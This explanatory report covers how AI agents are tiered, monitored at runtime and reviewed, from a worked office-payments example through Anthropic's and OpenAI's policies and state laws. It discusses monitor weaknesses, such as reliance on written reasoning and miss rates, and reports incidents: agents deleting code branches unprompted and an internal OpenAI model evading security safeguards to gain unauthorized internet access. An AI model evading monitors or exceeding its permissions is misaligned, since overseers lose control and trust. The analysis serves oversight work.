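The simulation doesn't show how often errors spread between real agents, because its data are synthetic and its blocking rule guarantees that exactly the dependent agents stop. It also leaves out the office's problem, since every top-tier agent in it starts a chain and so none relies on a lower-tier agent. In the office, the rule would stop payments if the lookup agent failed a test, but that agent's low tier means it is tested less. Narayanan and Nagaraj ask for at least 500 sample records of reasoning from a top-tier agent and only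 50 from one in the lowest tier. A firm could close this gap by placing each agent in at least as high a tier as the highest-tier agent that relies on it.

Zheng and colleagues would rate linked agents as one system. Each agent in ExxonMobil's drilling-data system reaches only the third capability level, but together they can break down a goal and complete it, which is the fourth level. Rating agents together also helps with problems that no single agent causes. IMDA gives the example of a customer-service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks them. Each may pass its own tests, in which case a rule that applies only when an agent fails would never take effect.

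### Whether fixed categories suit agents

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed tiers and levels are a poor fit for agents. The same model may summarize articles one moment and support a clinical decision the next. An agent's role can also change while its label stays the same. They cite credit-scoring tools that lenders classed as decision support. Human reviewers increasingly deferred to these tools, until the tools were making the decisions in practice.

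The same could happen in the office. Suppose the clerk must approve every payment the agent proposes, and in January she queries one in twenty. By June she approves them all within seconds. The agent now effectively decides who gets paid, although the clerk is still officially in control.

Engin and Hand propose continuously tracking three quantities: decision authority (who really decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without intervention) and accountability (how responsibility is shared when something goes wrong). Regulators and firms would then use these measurements to define categories, and move the boundaries when conditions change, much as lenders adjust the credit score they require. They suggest placing one boundary at the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. A hospital could watch for a shift in authority by recording how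 often doctors override a diagnostic system.

Such measurements can be ambiguous. If the clerk's queries fall from 5% to zero, she may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have stopped making mistakes. The firm could find out which by adding a few fake invoices to her queue. Accountability is harder to quantify, and Engin and Hand acknowledge that nobody has yet settled how to measure a system's position on each dimension.

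The main reply is that regulators need thresholds they can enforce. An inspector can check whether a firm required approval for payments above $5,000, but would struggle to prove that an agent's decision authority had crept from 0.4 to 0.6, and the firm would dispute the scale. Zheng and colleagues want a small number of stable levels for a related reason, so that different reviewers reach the same conclusion about similar systems.

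Engin and Hand accept much of this. They call categories essential for decisions and warn that rules that change too quickly create uncertainty. They would keep the EU's tiers as a baseline and use continuous tracking to adjust oversight within them. In the office example, the law could require approval above a fixed sum, and a sharp drop in the clerk's queries could trigger a new assessment. Any cutoff will still be somewhat arbitrary. Under the ARI, 18 points puts an agent in the second tier and 19 puts it in the third, and two careful reviewers could easily differ by a point.

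### Official guidance

Singapore's guidance on agents leaves companies to set most of the boundaries between risk tiers. The government launched the framework in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

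IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (the systems it can reach and what it can do in them) from its autonomy in deciding how to act. It lists factors that make failures more severe, such as access to sensitive data and hard-to-reverse actions, and factors that make them more likely, such as complex tasks or exposure to untrusted websites. IMDA itself sets no tiers and provides no formula. The tiers in its document come from companies such as Dayos and the drugmaker MSD. MSD sorts agents into five levels and sends the higher ones for technical review.

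IMDA gives more specific advice on human approval. It recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and it counts payments as irreversible. Elsewhere it describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, so the office could probably let small ones through. It prefers limits the agent cannot get around, such as a cap at the bank, to written instructions not to overspend. It also suggests monitoring how often human reviewers override an agent and how fast they respond, which would help catch the inattentive clerk.

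In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). TechInformed reports that the agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advise organizations to start with low-risk tasks before expanding autonomy. An office following this advice might let its agent read invoices for a few months before letting it prepare payments.

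Singapore is revising its approach. In October 2026 it launched a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) links the launch to reports of agents acting in unintended ways. A week earlier, a minister said the government was strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (CNA, 2026).

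## How agents are monitored while they work

A risk tier is a forecast of how much harm an agent could do. Continuous monitoring records and checks what the agent does while it runs, and lets a person or a program intervene.

### From the record to the response

Monitoring starts with a log of each step the agent takes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes that firms record the agent's identity, what it had done so far, the action it proposed, the risk score and the resulting decision. Firms would also record which version of the rules applied, so that an auditor can rerun the check and get the same answer. For the office agent, the entry for a payment would include the email that prompted it, the matching order, the amount and the account number. The log contains the data the firm is trying to protect, so access to it needs to be limited too.

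Checking an agent's action before it happens can prevent harm. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that sits between the agent and its tools. For example, when the agent asks to make a payment, the software holds the request, works out what the payment would change, and compares the result with the firm's policy. If the policy forbids the payment, the software blocks the request, and the agent gets a message that lets it try something else.

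A check that runs after an agent acts can detect harm from that action but not prevent it. Sometimes a firm has no other option, for instance when it rents an agent from a company that shares logs but offers no way to intercept actions. These checks are still useful because the firm can use the findings to stop the agent from starting its next task.

Kaptein and colleagues describe three outcomes of a check. The software can let the action go ahead, pause it and save the agent's work while alerting someone or asking for approval, or block it, end the task and report the incident. The firm can also lower the agent's limits or suspend it altogether. Only some completed actions can be reversed. A bank may recall a transfer the same afternoon, for example, but nobody can unsend an email. If the monitor itself fails, Kaptein and colleagues argue that agents should stop wherever regulation requires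 the controls, which would make some of the office's payments late.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already has checks of this kind. Anthropic had logged incidents in which its agents took actions on their own that nobody intended, such as deleting remote branches of code after misreading an instruction. It built an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that most individual and team subscribers would get this mode unless they chose otherwise.

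### Why checking each action alone is not enough

Suppose the office agent gets an email from a supplier's usual address saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the account number, matches a $4,800 invoice to a genuine order, and pays it. Each step is allowed, because the firm lets the agent read email, edit supplier records and pay matched invoices under $5,000. But if a criminal has broken into the supplier's mailbox, the payment goes to the criminal. The warning sign before the payment was that the account number had come from an unconfirmed email minutes earlier.

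The firm can't write that warning as an ordinary permission, because ordinary permissions depend on who is acting and the type of action. It could take away the agent's permission to edit records, but the clerk would then have to enter every genuine change herself.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether an agent's actions will lead to a violation. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether people can undo its actions. It turns these into a risk level, then looks up how often agents at that level on the same type of task committed a violation within a few steps.

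All testing of the monitor took place in a simulated environment, where an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet attempted 40 tasks over 357 runs. On 72 runs held back for testing, the monitor caught 94.7% of those that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 52.6% of the runs with violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones.

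Knowing only the type of task would have identified violating runs as well as the monitor did, so this result is weaker evidence for watching sequences than it looks. Every communication run and 80% of data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of runs in coding and system administration. A rule that flagged all communication and data-handling tasks before they began would have caught 180 of the 186 violating runs (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe ones (12%), which matches the monitor's rates.

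The monitor also had an advantage over the language model because it classified steps with the same method Dhodapkar and Pishori used to decide which runs were violations. That method relies mostly on which tools and files the agent used, so an email could count as a leak even if the agent had removed all the private data. The logical argument for watching sequences of steps is stronger than the evidence from this experiment.

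### Scoring a proposed action by what came before

Kaptein and colleagues express each policy as a function of the agent's whole path, meaning the steps it has taken so far:

π<sub>j</sub>(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P* is its path, and *s*\* is the action it proposes. Σ is a record shared across the firm's agents, such as which of them have seen confidential data. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy *j*. An ordinary permission is a simple policy that returns 0 for allowed actions and 1 for all others, whatever the path. An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't count as a policy here, because it makes a bad action less likely but can't stop one.

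The software then combines the policies into a single score, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>)(1 − π<sub>3</sub>)…

Suppose the office has three policies, and the agent proposes the $4,800 payment to the supplier's new account. The scores might be as follows.

| Policy | Before anyone confirms the account | After the clerk phones the supplier |
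|---|---|---|
| Account details came from an unconfirmed email | 0.20 | 0 |
| Amount is just under the $5,000 cap | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second payment to this supplier in a week | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Combined score | 0.22 | 0.03 |

If the firm allows actions that score below 0.05 and asks a person about those that score from 0.05 to 0.50, the payment waits. The clerk calls the number on the original contract, and the supplier confirms the change. Once her call is added to the path, the score drops to 0.03 and the payment goes out.

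The formula gives the true probability of a violation only if the policies' risks are independent. If two policies respond to the same warning sign, the formula counts it twice. The score also rises with the number of policies, as Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. Twenty policies that each score 0.01 combine to 0.18, which would hold up a payment that no single policy would have stopped.

A firm with many agents also needs a limit on their combined risk. Kaptein and colleagues propose that it maximize useful work while keeping the expected number of violating tasks at or below a budget, *B*. In their example, *B* = 0.1, so the firm tolerates an average of 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. Three ordinary office payments with risk scores of 0.03 each would use 0.09 of that budget, and a fourth would exceed it. A firm running a hundred such payments at once would need a budget of 3, or far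 lower scores. The framework has no rule for which task to stop when the budget runs out.

It also has a gap, because the budget counts only the risk score at a task's last step. The office agent files a receipt after it pays. Filing is harmless, so a task with a risky payment could still end with a score near zero unless the policies carry the earlier risk forward. Counting the score at each task's riskiest step instead would fix this.

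Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments. They describe a working product from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with. The product uses the scores as measures of seriousness because nobody yet has enough labeled records to convert them into probabilities. Until someone does, a budget of 0.1 is an arbitrary setting and can't be read as a number of violations.

### Estimating risk that nobody can observe directly

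A policy on paths works only if someone has thought of the dangerous sequence. An agent may also change gradually in ways that no written rule covers. Marín and Chaudhary would therefore allow an action only when

*S* ≥ *U* + *SB* + *RG* + ε

*S* is the evidence that the agent can act correctly, and ε is a safety margin. The other terms are estimates of hidden risk. *U* covers drift in the agent's behavior, which the system estimates by comparing the agent's recent mix of actions with its past mix. *SB* covers unfair treatment of particular groups, which the system estimates by comparing how often it blocks one group's transactions with how often it blocks everyone else's. *RG* covers the gap between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence, which the system estimates by searching for known patterns of fraud.

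They apply these estimates to their example of five $4,800 transfers. The agent's last 100 actions included 20 transfers, so a few more barely change the mix. After four transfers, the drift measure is 0.002 bits, far below its alarm threshold of 0.085. The pattern search blocks the fifth under a written rule against three or more transfers to one account that are each under $5,000 but together total more than $5,000. The drift estimate contributes nothing to this decision. The third transfer already fits the rule, but the system doesn't block one until the fifth, after $19,200 has been sent.

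The other example makes a better case for estimation. A lender's agent gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group, with the rate rising from 12% toward 38% over 500 applications while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%. The system tightens its controls at application 300, 108 applications before a standard statistical test would have raised the alarm. But its overall health score averages several risks. At application 300, the forecast based on that score puts trouble about 1,200 applications away, when the fairness limit is only 181 away.

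Both examples use assumed numbers, because Marín and Chaudhary have not tested their design, even in simulation. As evidence that agents drift, they cite Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which decline began after a median of 73 interactions.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts how an AI system will behave and infers hidden risk when the actual behavior differs. The monitor estimates whether the AI system's data, hardware or model best explains the difference, then adjusts whichever is most likely responsible.

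In an illustration of CENTRY, an assistant answers clinicians' questions about medication. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant says confidently that two drugs need no special review. The surprise is −ln(0.04), or 3.2, which is above the threshold of 2.5 for a closer look. CENTRY estimates a 98% probability that the data pose a raised risk, against 1% for the hardware and 4% for the model. It disables a dubious source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can answer confidently. CENTRY does this without medical knowledge, so it can't determine whether the original answer was wrong.

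Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration and have not tested CENTRY experimentally. They prove several mathematical guarantees, but under demanding assumptions. For example, when they derive a limit on how long the system takes to detect a lasting rise in risk, they assume that the monitor already has the size and start time of the underlying change.

### OpenAI's monitoring rules

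Large AI developers monitor agents on a much bigger scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and a pause in some training, set out new rules for the company's research. The rules cover all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. They also cover all tool use by Astra, a stronger model that might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had previously concentrated on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest.

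The monitoring has several stages. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's tool use, its available written reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

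OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like a general pause, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it applies only to the work that set off the alarm.

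The two periods can add up to an hour, not counting the time before the system flags the problem. An office agent that paid one $4,800 invoice a minute could send out $288,000 in that hour. Alerts on this schedule suit work inside a well-isolated environment, but for payments a firm also needs checks that act before the money leaves.

Another weakness is that the system relies on written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. Path-based monitoring also partly depends on the agent's cooperation. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan around their monitors, and they call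 this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not say how much of its total computing it monitors. The total cost is therefore unknown. Simpler monitors use almost no computing power. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor looks up a number in a table, which takes less than a millionth of a second.

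### False alarms when bad actions are rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when nearly all actions are harmless. Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on 10,000 real actions, and gu-log (2026) reports that it wrongly flagged 0.4% of them. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

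Suppose a group of offices uses a monitor with the same error rates, and their agents take 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches about 8 of the 10. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,990 harmless actions, or about 400. Only 2% of the alerts are real. In general,

share of alerts that are real = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, a fiftieth of Anthropic's figure. At three minutes each, the 408 alerts would take a clerk about 20 hours, and after dozens of false ones she may well stop looking closely.

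Test results can hide this problem. More than half of Dhodapkar and Pishori's test runs ended in a violation, so 36 of their monitor's 40 alerts were correct. The table shows what would happen if only one case in 1,000 were bad. It includes generic monitoring rules that other researchers tried on recorded agent runs; *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites the results.

| Monitor | Tested on | Bad cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Share of alerts that would be real |
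|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | Real actions | 83% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor | Simulated runs | 94.7% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Language model judging single steps | The same simulated runs | 52.6% | 38.2% | 0.1% |
| Generic monitoring rules | Recorded benchmark runs | 70.1% | 29.3% | 0.2% |

The classifier's rates are for single actions and the others are for whole runs, so the first row makes the classifier look more accurate than it is over a whole task. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of *n* actions as 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where each action has an independent probability *p* of a false alarm. At 0.4% per action, that is 18% for a task of 50 actions and 55% for one of 200. The true figures may be lower because false alarms are not always independent, since the same harmless habit can set off several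 in one task. But if the false-alarm rate per action stays fixed, the monitor will interrupt a larger share of tasks as agents take on longer ones.

A second stage of checking reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of real actions and missed 6.6% of overstepping actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That trade may be worthwhile for code that a programmer can restore but not for large bank transfers.

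Exact rules avoid much of the problem because they check narrower conditions. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a monitor that checks precisely defined conditions, such as whether a user has given consent. The monitor raised no false alarms in 200 harmless dialogues across four case studies, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 1.5%. The office can likewise check with certainty whether a payment exceeds $5,000 or whether anyone has confirmed a new account, but neither check can establish whether the invoice is forged. It makes sense to let exact rules block actions automatically, and to use estimated risk mainly to choose which of the remaining actions a person should examine.

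## Periodic review, independent evaluators and the power to order a stop

Monitoring can halt a single payment or task. Companies and regulators also have to decide whether an agent's controls still suit it and whether the model behind it should be in use at all. They do this on set dates, after particular events, or both.

### Review by calendar and review by trigger

Suppose the office firm reviews its payment agent every quarter. In June the reviewer finds that the clerk stopped phoning new suppliers in April, and that the agent still has a permission someone granted for a one-off job. Neither set off an alarm, because neither looked like a distinct event. Scheduled reviews catch slow changes like these and problems nobody thought to write a rule for, but they are poor at catching sudden changes. If the vendor replaces the model the day after a review, the new model could run for three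 months before anyone reviews it.

The firm can close that gap with a trigger, agreeing in advance that a new model, a new permission or a payment to a forger will lead to an immediate review. But a trigger works only for events that someone has listed and can recognize. The firm can easily tell that the vendor has installed a new model, but will have much more trouble noticing that the model has become able to hide its mistakes.

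Scheduled reviews can also miss existing problems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a scheduled report from August 2026 in which Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. No trigger based on a model's abilities would have caught this, because the fault was in the safeguards. But Anthropic had activated its stricter weapons safeguards only in May 2025, so the 11-month gap was probably still open when it published its first such report in February 2026. In August it downgraded its February verdict.

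### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Those reports are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

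Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If tests showed that a model had passed a certain level of ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because nobody yet knew what safeguards such models would need. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. In the second version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels."

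At first, the commitment let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Williams and Freund explain that the second version widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

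The triggers had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for its relevant models, and it says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous content. It had more trouble keeping to its testing schedule. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also doubled the time a model could go between them.

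### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer committed the company to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the accompanying announcement, including that it had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

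Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US federal government had done little. No single company could provide some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need. The research organization RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones.

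The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include keeping its ASL-3 protections. Its recommendations for the industry include making a "strong argument" that a highly capable model will not cause a catastrophe, a standard Anthropic does not promise to meet on its own. An appendix contains a conditional form of the old commitment. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed.

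Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers the company considered, its tests and safeguards, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report covers every public model, any internal model that does large-scale research autonomously, and other internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analyzed.

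Company experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether it is adequate and whether development can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the decision to continue relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

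Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed information that readers would need to judge the report's conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. They see almost the whole report and publish their own assessment, including whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. Since the executives decide before they notify the board, the public may not hear an outside opinion until more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the review before the board considers the report.

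The company has revised the policy four times since February. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and later that month it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current in early December.

The threshold that matters most for agents concerns automated AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the work, plausibly because of automation. Twice the pace means two years of progress in one. If training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year,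 the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at double the pace would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

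Outside review is compulsory only if a particular model is highly capable, and a forecast about the company's overall pace does not obviously make any current model qualify. Meeting the threshold also commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behavior, but does not oblige the company to stop.

### Whether a company can bind itself

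Critics of the rewrite say that a rule means little if its author can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company doesn't have to publish the new text until the day it takes effect. Williams and Freund say that many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, that Anthropic failed to correct them, and that some now doubt its new commitments too. They also think Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped the commitment, because breaking a public promise would have hurt it more than publishing an unfavorable report.

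The timing of some changes supports the critics. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders in general. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Two weeks later, the rewrite replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the old rule did not require one.

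The main reply is that the old promise was weaker than it looked and gave the company bad incentives. A company has a reason not to declare that a threshold has been crossed if doing so could force a pause. Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and publish more about its decisions. They prefer the last, though their first reaction to the rewrite was negative. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

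Events since then give the reply some support. In November Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare a major threshold met, rather than waiting for clearer evidence. It might have taken longer to do so if the declaration had required it to pause. It has also held back when no rule required it to, though a company that stops voluntarily can also decide when to resume. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

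The 2026 policy also includes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Non-binding goals can evidently produce results. But Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result, which is what Williams and Freund mean by saying that the company is grading its own homework.

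These policies are therefore weak constraints but a useful record. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison for most new versions, so anyone can see what it removed, although what outsiders can do about it depends on the law.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have made parts of this system mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

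Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which partly addresses the complaint that companies can ignore their own rules. But the developer can still change the framework, and the law may not cover promises made elsewhere. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would not obviously violate SB 53.

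New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of discovering it, while California allows up to 15 days.

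Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Until the audits begin in 2028, the three states will depend mostly on what developers and their employees tell them.

California and New York also require the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use described earlier, which give officials a scheduled review of models the public can't see. But all three laws mainly require companies to disclose and report, though Illinois adds an outside check. None requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

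Anthropic supported all three. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real problems. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later. By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived and disclosure was no longer enough.

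### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

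Six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first major report to test this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether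 its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

Anthropic's reason is serious, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help others do the same. But readers cannot check the reasoning themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's.

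In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR does not deserve that trust. Gyges says METR has too few staff, and cites its own statement that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research center that hosts staff from AI companies. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such connections would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

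METR's work since then weakens the first charge but not the second. On the day it published its assessment, METR also released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably not have published that. But METR can only publish, and it depends on Anthropic's permission for access, whereas a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator that can order the bank to change course.

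OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having several evaluators reduces the risk that one group's friendships or blind spots will shape the findings. But if the scope is narrow, an evaluator studying a model's behavior may never see the records of how the company trained it.

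### Who can order a stop

The people with the most direct power to stop a frontier model currently work for the company that built it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision in most cases. The board ranks above them but normally learns of their decision afterwards. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, described earlier, staff should pause an activity if they can't quickly show that a serious alarm is false.

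Companies have used this power. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. Anthropic delayed training as a precaution rather than in response to an incident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot make the company reach that conclusion.

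Governments have less direct control. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. In the United States, one bill would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down their systems. This matters because an order to stop has no effect if nobody can carry it out. The office firm, for instance, should know before an emergency whether switching off its payment agent also cancels the transfers the agent has already scheduled. Being able to shut a system down does not determine who may order it or on what evidence.

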